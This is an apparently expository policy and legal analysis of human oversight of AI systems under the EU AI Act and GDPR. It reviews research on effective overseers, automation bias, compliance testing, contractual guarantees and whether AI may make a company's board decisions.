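Article 22 helps to establish whether a human took a real part in a decision, but a reviewer who takes part can still do the job badly. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) tried to define what a reviewer needs to do it well. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and base their definition on the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. Their definition sets four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer who meets all four is effective, and one who lacks any of them is not.

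**Causal power** means that the overseer can establish a "sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", so that they can change the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that assesses university applicants, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem. The overseer lacks causal power if they can only watch, or if they have what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that is broken or interventions that the organisation routinely ignores. Time pressure can have the same effect if the overseer has only a split second to override an output.

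**Epistemic access** means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They have to know that a risk exists, which action would reduce it and what else that action would do. This can require more than technical training, though not perfect knowledge. A recruiter who does not know that parental leave explains many employment gaps may see nothing wrong with a program that ranks applicants with gaps lower. Even a well-informed overseer can overlook relevant facts after seeing the system's answer first. A judge who reads that a defendant has a high risk of reoffending may notice mainly the information that fits the score. One remedy is to have the overseer form an opinion before seeing the output.

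**Self-control** means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. An exhausted or drunk person may lack it, and so may a healthy person whose job is badly designed. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer of self-driving vehicles whose work is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off. The stop button works and the overseer knows what it does, but does not press it in time. Quick reactions are compatible with self-control, so a worker who hits the button by reflex to protect a colleague still counts as an effective overseer.

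To have **fitting intentions**, or "intentions that are fitting for their role", the overseer must want to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests. The clearest example of failure is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. More ordinary conflicts between duties can also cause problems. A personnel manager may have to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates, and these tasks conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who appear less suitable. An employer can create a similar problem by demanding a written report for every override, because an overseer who expects an override to be hard to justify may let a bad output stand.

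Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. They summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An employer therefore cannot make a clerk morally responsible for a harmful decision just by naming the clerk as overseer. If the clerk could not have changed the decision, the responsibility lies with someone else, such as a manager who could have. Sterz and colleagues warn that legal responsibility follows different rules.

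Training can improve all four conditions, particularly if it exposes overseers to the system's mistakes before they encounter such mistakes at work. Exhaustion and automation bias can weaken every condition except causal power. Automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because overseers reasonably turn their attention to other tasks when the system is nearly always right. They may also become careless if nothing goes wrong for a while.

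Most of the conditions have a counterpart in the AI Act. The overseer's powers to override and stop a system correspond to causal power and self-control, while the requirements to understand the system and interpret its output correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, since the Act regulates what people do rather than what they want. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) covers understanding the output but does not mention the input. In the insulin pump example, a doctor who understood the proposed dose would still need to know that the blood reading it was based on was corrupt.

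The definition is useful for diagnosing a failure, but Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They defend this vagueness by arguing that overseers in a factory and in a personnel department need different kinds of knowledge and power. But an authority deciding whether a company complies still needs some way to measure oversight.

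### Testing for compliance

Two members of the team took up that problem in a later position paper with a researcher from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments.

A checklist turns the legal requirements into items that an auditor can tick off, such as whether the company has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has received training, and whether there is a stop button. These items are easy to check and resemble the audits companies already know, but they show only that the company has taken certain steps. An overseer can take a course on automation bias and still approve everything. Longer checklists do not necessarily solve this, because an auditor could always add more items, such as the overseer's skills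 or the length of shifts.

An experiment measures what overseers do. The company might have them monitor the system for a set period and record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. It could also compare several designs, such as different ways of explaining a score, and keep the one that works best.

This gives much better evidence but costs far more. Designing the study and interpreting the results require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. One study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion, and results from a hospital may not apply to a bank. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the test whenever it updates the system or replaces an overseer.

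Some requirements are hard to test by either method because there is no agreed right answer. A system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so two auditors may disagree about whether an overseer missed an unfair rejection. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best possible. The same uncertainty might lead small businesses without a compliance department not to use AI.

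Langer and colleagues recommend a middle way between the two methods. For example, an auditor could begin with a checklist and add an experiment if the results are not clear enough. They also want standards to be updated as research on automation bias and error detection develops, and they want studies of what the oversight requirements achieve in practice. Psychologists and specialists in human-computer interaction should help design the tests.

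The suggested sequence could miss a company whose overseer approves everything, though, because the company could still meet every item on the checklist, and that clear result would not trigger an experiment. A small practical test for every important system would be safer. One affordable option is the forced-error mode that Spain's AI agency recommends. Because the company knows which mistakes are deliberate, it can count how many the overseer catches. It should also count how many correct outputs the overseer overturns.

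### When oversight reduces errors

An overseer can introduce errors as well as remove them, so both must be counted. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and 50 of them are wrong. The overseer reviews all 1,000, catches 60% of the wrong ones and overturns 10% of the right ones.

The overseer corrects 30 of the 50 errors and leaves 20, but also overturns 10% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 95 errors. After the review there are 115 errors, more than twice as many as without it.

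The general rule is simple. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of right outputs that the overseer overturns. The share of wrong decisions after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Oversight reduces the number of errors only if the overseer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so the overseer's catch rate must be more than 19 times the rate at which they overturn right outputs. In the example it is only six times as high.

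The following table varies the rates.

| Errors before review, per 1,000 | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overturned | Errors left | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 10% | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 50 | 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 200 | 60% | 10% | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 10 | 60% | 2% | 4 | about 20 | about 24 |

Catching more errors helps little in this example. An overseer who caught all 50 errors would still do more harm than good if they overturned more than 5.3% of the correct outputs. For an overseer who caught 60% of the errors, the limit is about 3.2%. Training that only teaches people to be suspicious could therefore make results worse if it also leads them to reject more correct outputs.

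Whether oversight reduces errors also depends on the system's accuracy. The original overseer reduces errors in a system that is wrong 200 times in 1,000, but increases them in one that is wrong 50 times. An overseer who overturns only 2% of correct outputs reduces errors in the system with 50, but more than doubles them in a system with 10. As AI systems become more accurate, overseers need to overturn a smaller share of correct outputs for their review to remain useful.

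The number of overrides is also a poor measure of oversight. The overseer in the original example overturns 125 decisions, which might look like careful work in the company's logs, but only 30 of those overrides are justified. A colleague who approved everything would leave 50 errors instead of 115. But approving everything would still be token review under Article 22, and a rejected applicant would have no one to consider her objections.

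Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but often they are not. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are all-clears from a medical screening system, and 50 of the patients are in fact ill. The overseer finds 30 of them and sends 95 healthy people for an unnecessary second test. The number of errors rises from 50 to 115, but most people would accept 95 extra tests to find 30 serious illnesses. Ignoring the overseer's time, the review is worthwhile if missing an illness is more than about 3.2 times as bad as an unnecessary test (95 divided by 30). It might not be worthwhile if the second test were a risky operation.

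A company can also improve the result by choosing which outputs the overseer reviews. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a tool could filter out hiring assessments that are obviously fair and leave the rest to a person. Suppose such a tool selects 200 of the original 1,000 outputs, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. At the same rates as before, the overseer corrects 24 errors and creates 16, so the number of wrong outputs falls from 50 to 42. The other 10 wrong outputs get no human review, which could be a serious problem if they all concern the same group of applicants.

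## Whether human oversight makes AI more trustworthy

Counting errors can show whether an overseer improves a system's decisions, but the people affected rarely see the count. A bank may tell loan applicants that an employee checks every automated decision. The applicants may then rely on the bank's AI more readily, although they cannot know whether the checks catch any errors.

### Trust and trustworthiness

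A trustworthy AI system deserves reliance because it is accurate and fair enough for its task and, when it fails, someone corrects the result and answers for it. Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not it is trustworthy. A patient may distrust a well-tested diagnostic system simply because it is a machine, and a clerk may trust a poor system because its interface looks professional.

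*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human takes part in the decision. This fits the Act's aim of encouraging the use of AI by building public confidence. But the paper also points out that overseers have often performed poorly. A company with an ineffective overseer may therefore gain trust that its system does not deserve, and people may accept decisions they would otherwise have challenged.

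### The reasons for oversight

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find three reasons in the literature why human oversight is supposed to make AI fairer: it catches errors and bias, makes someone accountable, and brings empathy into the decision.

Their example for errors and bias is border control, where AI systems analyse airline passenger records to find possible criminals. Because the systems produce only probabilities, a police officer reviews each result before deciding whether to investigate a passenger, partly in the hope of correcting the systems' bias.

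One argument for human oversight is that it provides accountability. An AI system has no legal personality, so a court cannot make it compensate a victim, and the threat of liability does not deter it. If a doctor reviews and confirms an AI diagnosis, the doctor can answer for a mistake. Under the AI Act, however, the provider and the deployer have duties even if nobody reviews individual decisions. Human oversight therefore mainly adds a person who can explain a particular decision and correct it.

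Empathy matters when the data leave out something important. Corrêa and colleagues describe a student who keeps failing assignments. A teacher who talks to the student may discover that they have an undiagnosed learning disability or look after younger siblings, and can then extend the deadlines. A system given only the marks would penalise the student. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, likewise calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous lending cases.

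Researchers can test the claim about errors by comparing decisions with and without an overseer. Accountability and empathy are harder to measure, and someone who values them might accept slightly less accurate decisions to get them.

### Where the Act falls short

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice, and they identify four gaps.

The provider chooses most of the oversight measures but may know little about where the deployer will use the system. For example, a software firm might not know that many of a supermarket chain's applicants are returning from parental leave. The Act lets the provider collect information from deployers once the system is on the market, but does not require the two to plan oversight together before the deployer first uses the system. The written agreements that the Act requires are between the provider and its suppliers,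 not between the provider and deployers.

The measures are also mostly technical. Article 14 covers interfaces and stop buttons but does not explicitly mention organisational measures, such as a procedure for handling an overseer's warning. Corrêa and colleagues fear that this puts too much of the burden on the overseer, whom they call the "last and weakest link in the oversight chain".

The Act treats explanations only as a help to overseers, but people may not read an explanation closely and may take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. The Act also does not expressly require deployers to give overseers enough time. Corrêa and colleagues accept that one fixed period could not suit every system, but think the Act could have required sufficient time for the system in question.

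### Experiments up to 2024

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured both trust and accuracy. In autumn 2021 they asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict American high-school students' percentile ranks in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the estimate they chose unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

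Participants who could not make adjustments chose the model 66% of the time. Allowing adjustments increased trust in the model, raising this share by 7 percentage points and making participants more confident in their predictions. But it also made the predictions slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not intervene.

Participants adjusted 63% of the model's estimates, so rubber-stamping was not the main problem. But they changed 60% of the worst estimates, those wrong by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others, and they also made smaller changes to the worst ones. One likely reason is that participants had the same nine facts as the model, so both could be wrong about an unusual student. A teacher who knew the student might have done better.

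The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger study with professionals, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In summer 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had already done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

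About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the second group followed the fair AI.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias towards women but not the bias towards Germans. With the generic AI, the professionals favoured men over women. Still, they often overruled the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, and earned no more than colleagues who had no AI.

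These results also bear on empathy and accountability. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than an AI. But when asked before the experiment, Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians. Human judgement may therefore mainly help applicants who resemble the overseer. Participants also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so an overseer may not object to discrimination that suits the employer. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

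*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

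People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a medium to large effect), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, a small effect). AI advice therefore tends to improve people's decisions, but adding a person to a good AI system can make the results worse.

The outcome depended on who was better at the task. If people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). If the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

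| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, overseers are least useful for tasks at which the AI is clearly better than they are. But the meta-analysis covers only the performance measures that researchers chose to study, so it does not count the benefit of an overseer who adds accountability without improving accuracy. It also excludes tasks that people or AI cannot do alone.

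Medical experiments found similar problems. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the problem but did not prevent it.

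Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with a large language model did not score significantly higher than those without it, with medians of 76% and 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

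### What later studies found

Automation bias persists, even though AI systems have become much more capable since these experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The finding about effort supports the warning by Sterz and colleagues about demanding a written report for every override.

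*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with help from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. It was hard to find assistance that improved their judgements. Overseers can know that a system makes mistakes, which is close to what Article 14 requires, without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied how people oversee AI agents that write software. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

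They then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct. In others it had either a fault that made an automatic check fail or a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how confident they felt.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The experiment involved just 36 people and one kind of work, so it cannot establish how often overseers elsewhere miss errors. But many of the errors the AI Act is meant to prevent are also silent. For example, when a recruitment program marks down an applicant for taking parental leave, no check fails and the shortlist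 looks normal.

Other research suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias when they work in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that found bias had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and the workers had little reason to check the AI carefully. Three studies with experts and realistic tasks also found automation bias, but in a much weaker form.

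The experts in the Commission's study also had relevant jobs and a financial incentive, yet still followed discriminatory advice. Expertise may reduce overreliance without removing an overseer's own biases. It is also unclear how well these results apply to daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real settings.

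### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar who studies government algorithms, used this kind of evidence to criticize oversight rules. In 2019 he and Yiling Chen had given people case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

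In a 2022 article, Green argued that the evidence did not support the belief that people can oversee algorithms as the rules expect. If they cannot, a rule requiring human involvement gives only superficial protection. It may even do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable. An authority criticized for using a biased algorithm can reply that an official always has the final say, and keep using the algorithm.

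Green also argued that such rules can shift responsibility from those who chose or built the system to the person who operates it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

*The Parliament Magazine* describes how a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent, and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. An operator in that position is easy to blame but has almost no chance of preventing the death.

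The objection applies more to Article 22 GDPR than to the AI Act. Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22's prohibition. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must meet the requirements on data quality and accuracy even when a person oversees it, and companies face the fines for breaching the oversight rules. A company could still discipline its overseer for a failure caused by bad software or an impossible workload.

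### Replies to the objection

Some researchers hope to make oversight work by changing the interface. One method is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that this reduces overreliance, but it takes more time and the software must allow it. Corrêa and colleagues recommend flexible interfaces because a deployer cannot require an independent judgement if the provider's interface always shows the AI's answer first.

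Explanations have a mixed record. Vaccaro and colleagues found they made no significant difference on average, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they can increase trust in wrong medical recommendations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone. For example, if a recruitment program lists an applicant as having a forklift licence and highlights the relevant line of the CV, the recruiter can check this in seconds, whereas a list of numerical weights would give her much less to check.

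Another option is to divide the work so that the AI handles only the parts it does better. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis tried this. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

Interfaces cannot solve every problem. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A clear warning cannot help with a silent defect, because the system does not recognise that anything may be wrong.

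Training is meant to improve the overseer's own abilities. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models if they are also trained in AI. The professionals in the Commission's study asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the system. Corrêa and colleagues propose teaching overseers about automation bias and other psychological effects. But the mammography results suggest that training alone may not be enough, since even very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

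Green proposed moving from individual to institutional oversight. A public authority would first have to justify using an algorithm and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan through a democratic process, and the authority could adopt the algorithm only with approval. The main decision would therefore come before the system is in use, when rejecting it is still realistic. The proposal fits government better than business, because a private employer has no electorate to consult. Regulators or workers' representatives would have to take on part of the electorate's role.

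Institutions can also improve oversight after a system is in use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes oversight as first a problem of organisational design and then one of interfaces. TechDispatch (2025), a technology briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, calls for stable, healthy and fair working conditions for overseers. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and review the overrides for bias. This could reveal, for instance, that a recruiter mostly overrules the program in favour of applicants of her own nationality, a pattern nobody would notice from a single case.

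A stricter response to Green's demand for evidence is to allow a system into use only after its overseers have passed a test. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in *The Parliament Magazine* called for it to require tests of human oversight. Article 14 of the final Act requires effective oversight but does not specifically require testing how well the deployer's overseers perform.

Such a test would need a reasonable number of cases. Suppose a company plants 20 errors and its overseer catches 12, or 60%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. With 200 planted errors and 120 caught, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The company would also have to count the correct outputs that the overseer overturned, as the earlier error-rate example showed.

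A test before use also becomes less informative over time, because people who know they are being tested may be more careful than they are months later, after thousands of correct outputs. Planting errors during ordinary work would give better evidence, and the company could repeat the test after changing the system or the overseer's workload. If the overseers failed, the company would have to redesign the process, limit the system's use or stop using it. Testing is a stronger reply to Green than training or a new interface alone, because it can show that oversight does not work.

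### A model of contractual penalties

A company could also back its claims about oversight with a financial guarantee. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models a provider of AI-assisted professional work, such as an audit, that says capable people oversee the AI. The client cannot tell whether this is true, especially if the AI rarely fails, so the provider promises to pay a fixed sum if the work turns out to be defective. A large promise costs less for providers with effective overseers, because they prevent some of the failures. Clients can therefore use such a promise to identify those providers.

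The "penalty" in the model is the part of this contractual payment that exceeds the client's actual loss. It is not a fine under the AI Act. For the promise to work, the payment must meet three conditions:

- It must be large enough to make up for failures that the client cannot prove.
- The provider must be able to pay it from its own capital or insurance.
- The courts must be willing to enforce it.

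Let *v* be the client's loss, *θ* the probability of proving a failure, *K* the most that the provider can pay, and *m* the multiple of the loss that courts enforce. The promised payment *L* must then satisfy

*v*/*θ* ≤ *L* ≤ min(*K*, *mv*).

If the client loses €100,000 and can prove 60% of failures, the payment must be at least about €167,000. If a court enforced payment of only the actual loss, the promise would be useless. Bauer assumes that failures become harder to prove if the producer and the reviewer use the same underlying AI model, because they may then make the same errors.

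Courts in England can enforce more than the actual loss. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a payment clause is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest. Bauer builds the model on three main assumptions:

- If a court recognises effective human backup as a legitimate interest, it enforces the promise up to a fixed maximum. Otherwise it enforces only the actual loss.
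- The court recognises this interest only if promises of that kind can work at the multiple the market expects. If they cannot, clients do not pay for human backup, providers do not maintain it, and there is nothing to protect.
- Cases differ in how easily clients can prove a failure and how far the AI models share errors.

Expectations about the law then influence the law itself. If *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise works at the expected multiple *m*, and *λ* is the most that courts add to the actual loss, the next expected multiple is

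*m*′ = 1 + *λF*(*m*).

For England, Bauer sets *λ* at 3, so the maximum is four times the loss. If companies expect courts to enforce twice the loss, then with Bauer's figures promises work in about 46% of cases, and the expected multiple rises to 2.38. More promises then work, so the multiple rises to about 3.12, then 3.98, and finally 4. If companies start by expecting 1.5 times the loss, promises work in only about 1% of cases, and the expected multiple falls to 1.03 and then to 1, where it stays.

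Bauer mainly finds that the same legal rule can lead to either of these stable outcomes. The dividing line for England is about 1.77 times the loss. Promises of payment can help to certify effective oversight above that line but eventually stop working below it. With the values Bauer chose for the United States and Austria, where courts allow little or nothing above the actual loss, only the lower outcome is possible.

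A shortage of insurance can push a market from the higher outcome to the lower one. Insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If these exclusions keep the amount providers can pay below 1.77 times the loss for long enough, courts in the model no longer see working promises that they could protect, and expectations fall. Restoring the insurance later does not reverse the fall, but a short interruption does no lasting damage. Bauer therefore recommends keeping insurance above the dividing line and having courts or professional bodies clarify that human backup is a legitimate interest.

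Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, chose the numbers from legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from market data. A computer proof confirms the logic behind the irreversible fall, but not the numbers or the legal assumptions. Companies might avoid the problem by writing the payment as an ordinary price adjustment, which the penalty rule does not cover. The cost of this redrafting limits the economic loss.

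The model also assumes that providers can build effective oversight if clients pay for it. The experiments on overseers give some reason to doubt this. As of September 2026, Bauer knew of no court that had recognised human backup as a legitimate interest under the *Cavendish* test. If an English court refused to recognise it, the model would no longer have the higher outcome for England as well.

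## Whether EU oversight rules stop AI from running a company

Scholars disagree about whether EU oversight rules allow a company's board to leave its decisions to AI. Hickman and Petrin conclude from the 2019 Guidelines that AI may complement directors but apparently not replace them. In *AI and Strategic Decisions*, Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026) read the AI Act as implicitly permitting fully automated decisions, but they consider its safeguards inadequate for a board's most important choices. Most experiments on oversight involve people who check many similar cases, such as job applications or medical scans, while boards make fewer and larger decisions.

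### The argument that AI may only assist

Hickman and Petrin start from the Guidelines' principle of respect for human autonomy, under which AI should "augment, complement and empower" human skills, and the division of work between people and machines should leave people a meaningful choice. The Guidelines require human oversight for AI to be trustworthy, so an AI that ran a company without meaningful human input would not qualify, however good its decisions were. Assisted and augmented AI can meet the requirement because directors keep at least a share of the decision.

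The Guidelines' right not to be subject to fully automated decisions has a similar effect on part of a manager's work. Hickman and Petrin suggest that, besides hiring and firing, customer complaints, dealings with investors and whistleblowing procedures might need human involvement because they can significantly affect people. An AI managing a large company alone would soon have to handle one of these matters.

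Hickman and Petrin conclude only that the Guidelines "do not appear to allow" fully autonomous AI. The expert group had in mind leaders who oversee AI and did not address companies led by AI.

They also doubt whether the law should require human oversight. They cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu, who attributes poor supervision of machines to boredom, automation bias and alert fatigue, in which people stop responding after too many warnings. Koulu finds that legal scholars still widely want humans to stay in control, for reasons such as liability and democratic legitimacy rather than better results.

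Anyone who can overrule an AI manager has the final say, so human oversight gives the company a new layer of leaders with the human limitations it hoped to avoid by using AI. These overseers must also know the business well enough to step in, and Hickman and Petrin expect that knowledge to fade if people stop doing the work themselves.

As an alternative, they suggest letting companies choose their own level of human involvement while making them liable for the harm they cause. A company would then have a financial reason to keep overseers who prevent costly mistakes. This would work only if victims could prove what caused the harm and the company could afford to pay.

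### The argument that the Act permits full automation

According to Mozzarelli and Schneider, EU law treats AI as a product that people must keep safe. Article 14 lets overseers reject a system's output or stop the system, but it does not require a person to take part in the decision. Mozzarelli and Schneider infer that lawmakers accept fully automated decisions if a human supervises them. They also cite the removal of Parliament's proposed general principles for all AI as support.

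Their focus on outputs is slightly too narrow, since overseers must also understand the system's limits and monitor its operation. But the two-person check for biometric identification supports their inference, because lawmakers required human confirmation there and did not extend that rule to other high-risk systems.

The two interpretations are closer than they appear. Hickman and Petrin think AI-based management is feasible if humans monitor it or remain in command, and the permission Mozzarelli and Schneider find also depends on human supervision. Both could allow software to set a supermarket chain's prices all day while a manager watches the results.

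Neither the Guidelines nor the preamble to the Act settles whether AI may run a company. The Guidelines are non-binding, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring them. The preamble, which describes AI as a tool for people, may help a court interpret an unclear article but cannot add a duty missing from the articles. The Act's permission is also limited, because company law may still require the directors to approve a takeover even if nothing in the Act prevents an AI from approving it.

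### Routine and strategic decisions

Mozzarelli and Schneider distinguish decisions by how completely people can specify them in advance. For routine decisions, such as those in high-frequency trading and money-laundering checks, people have already chosen the relevant facts and criteria, and the machine applies them. If the supermarket chain's software orders milk whenever stock falls below a set level, a manager can easily check whether it followed the rule. Mozzarelli and Schneider think human oversight may be enough for such decisions, though they acknowledge Sele and Chugunova's finding that people are worse at correcting large errors than small ones.

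No complete set of rules exists for strategic decisions, such as a merger or the appointment of a board member. A retail chain, for example, might want to buy a rival for its shops or its warehouses, or to keep a competitor from buying it. Each aim could justify a different price, and no calculation can show which aim is right. Many decisions fall somewhere between strategic ones and those that rules fully cover.

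More data solves only part of the problem. Mozzarelli and Schneider give the example of an AI with too few records to predict how many days a director will be ill over the next three years. More records could improve that forecast, but even a flawless calculation may favour the wrong candidate if it does not account for whether two directors can work together.

Article 14 is a poor safeguard for such decisions because it aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The chain could overpay for its rival by €200 million without harming any of these, and an overseer who looked only for risks to them would then have no reason to intervene.

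If the overseer also had to check the business judgement, they would have to reconsider the whole takeover, including factors that the AI had left out. Mozzarelli and Schneider warn that the overseer's responsibility for every mistake would then come close to strict liability (liability without fault). They compare the overseer to someone in a self-driving car whose software hands back control just before a crash.

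They also argue that company law mainly controls how directors reach strategic decisions, because nobody can specify the correct result in advance. Directors owe duties, risk personal liability and must persuade their colleagues. In the paper's words, "the algorithm optimises, but the board weighs". If software makes part of the decision, these safeguards do not apply to that part. This resembles a company with a sole director, whose reasoning nobody else hears.

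In an earlier article, Petrin predicted that software could reproduce a board's combined knowledge, group deliberation and diversity. Mozzarelli and Schneider reply that several algorithms would not provide the same diversity, because incentives do not affect algorithms as they affect people. They base their case on legal reasoning and studies of other tasks, not on measurements of how boards decide with AI. They also assume that AI works well only in narrow fields, which is less true of current general-purpose models.

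Still, they reject a ban on AI in strategic decisions, partly because people would use it secretly. They cite a Salesforce survey of 14,000 workers in 14 countries, more than a quarter of whom used AI at work. Of those users, 55% lacked formal approval and 40% used it despite an explicit ban. Directors who used AI secretly would probably do so without training or safeguards.

Mozzarelli and Schneider would instead require a decision made with AI to be legally equivalent to one made without it. For example, if an independent director monitored the executives through an AI system that the executives had chosen, the law would have to establish whether the director was still independent. Hickman and Petrin cite a related warning that managers may choose programmers and designs that serve their own interests.

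### Four uses in the boardroom

Whether Article 14 applies depends on what the board uses AI for. Suppose the supermarket chain's board uses it to analyse a merger, summarise board papers, select a new chief executive and dismiss staff. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive, and only a formal amendment can change it. The AI is therefore not high-risk merely because a decision is important to the company.

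**Analysing a merger** is not on the list. Where a listed use concerns natural persons, the draft excludes systems that assess only companies, such as a program that rates a company's creditworthiness from its balance sheet. An AI that values the rival from its accounts could therefore recommend the largest purchase in the chain's history without counting as high-risk.

The AI would fall into the high-risk class if it also rated the rival's store managers to decide who keeps a job. Splitting the work among several programs would not avoid the rules, because the Commission assesses linked components as a whole, including AI agents that coordinate their actions. The law firm Freshfields describes the exception for preparatory components as limited, and the exception covers only components that are genuinely separable. The valuation program could stay outside the high-risk class if it worked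 independently and did not contribute to the staffing decisions.

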